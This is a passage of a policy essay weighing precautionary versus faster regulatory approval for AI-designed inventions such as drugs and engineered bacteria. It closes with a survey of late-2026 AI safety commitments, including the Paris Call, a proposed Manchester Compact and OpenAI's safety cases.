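A gatekeeper could also refuse any invention it cannot check, as Frances Kelsey in effect did with thalidomide. The rule puts the cost of finding evidence on the company, which can best afford it and has the most to gain.

But as a general rule it would be far too strict, because nobody can fully check anything. The FDA has never been able to rule out every rare harm before approving a drug. The rule makes sense only for inventions that could do great and irreversible harm, and even then a gatekeeper should say what evidence would change its decision. If no feasible study could produce that evidence, as might be true of an organism that alters ecosystems over a century, elected politicians should decide whether to take the risk, knowing how uncertain the experts are.

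### The case for faster approval

The bacterium's figures also support the other side. If AI produces ten times as many good inventions and the queue moves at its old speed, the public loses ten times as much by waiting. The present is also dangerous. Fertiliser pollutes rivers, pulmonary fibrosis kills half its patients within a few years, and attackers can exploit a software flaw while an agency considers the repair. An agency that compares new inventions with perfection rather than with what people use now will reject too many.

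Slow review also favours large companies, which can survive a three-year wait that would bankrupt a small rival. If AI makes the average design safer, a larger share of the same reviewers' alarms will be false, as the earlier arithmetic about rare dangerous designs showed.

These are strong reasons to approve many inventions faster. For a sorting routine with a checked proof, or a radio chip that passes its measurements, approval could be automatic unless a reviewer objects within a few weeks. A mistake in such cases does limited harm, and the agency can reverse it.

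The best way to speed up the bacterium's review is to spend more money on it. Canadian farmers harvest spring wheat by about September and Argentine farmers harvest theirs around December, so researchers who used both countries could fit three growing seasons into about eighteen months, though some of the seasons would overlap. That would avoid about $150 million in delay costs for each good strain, which is five times the cost of the whole review. The shorter trial would not reveal harms that take three years to build up in the soil, so ecologists would have to judge whether such harm was likely.

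Approving first and testing afterwards is riskier than testing first. It can be right for dying patients, but Biogen ended the confirmatory trial of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm before establishing whether the drug helped patients. Conditional approval should therefore require the company to set aside money for the later study, and should expire if the study isn't finished. Neither safeguard would work for an organism that had already spread.

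### What governments and companies had promised by late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and it does not specify who decides when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts may prove more useful than the testing, since a fault one company finds in its model may well exist in another's.

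Three weeks later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for a British law on AI in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles of this kind should come first, so British regulators may wait some time for any new powers.

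OpenAI has promised more. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said it would write safety cases for its models and review each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it. A nuclear regulator might ask for much the same staged release and safety case, but here the company reviews itself.

These promises are about AI models, and safer models should help prevent some dangerous inventions, for instance by refusing to design them. But a drug or bacterium that a model designs will still go to the agency that handles drugs or bacteria. That agency will have to pay for specialists, laboratories and trial plots out of its own budget.
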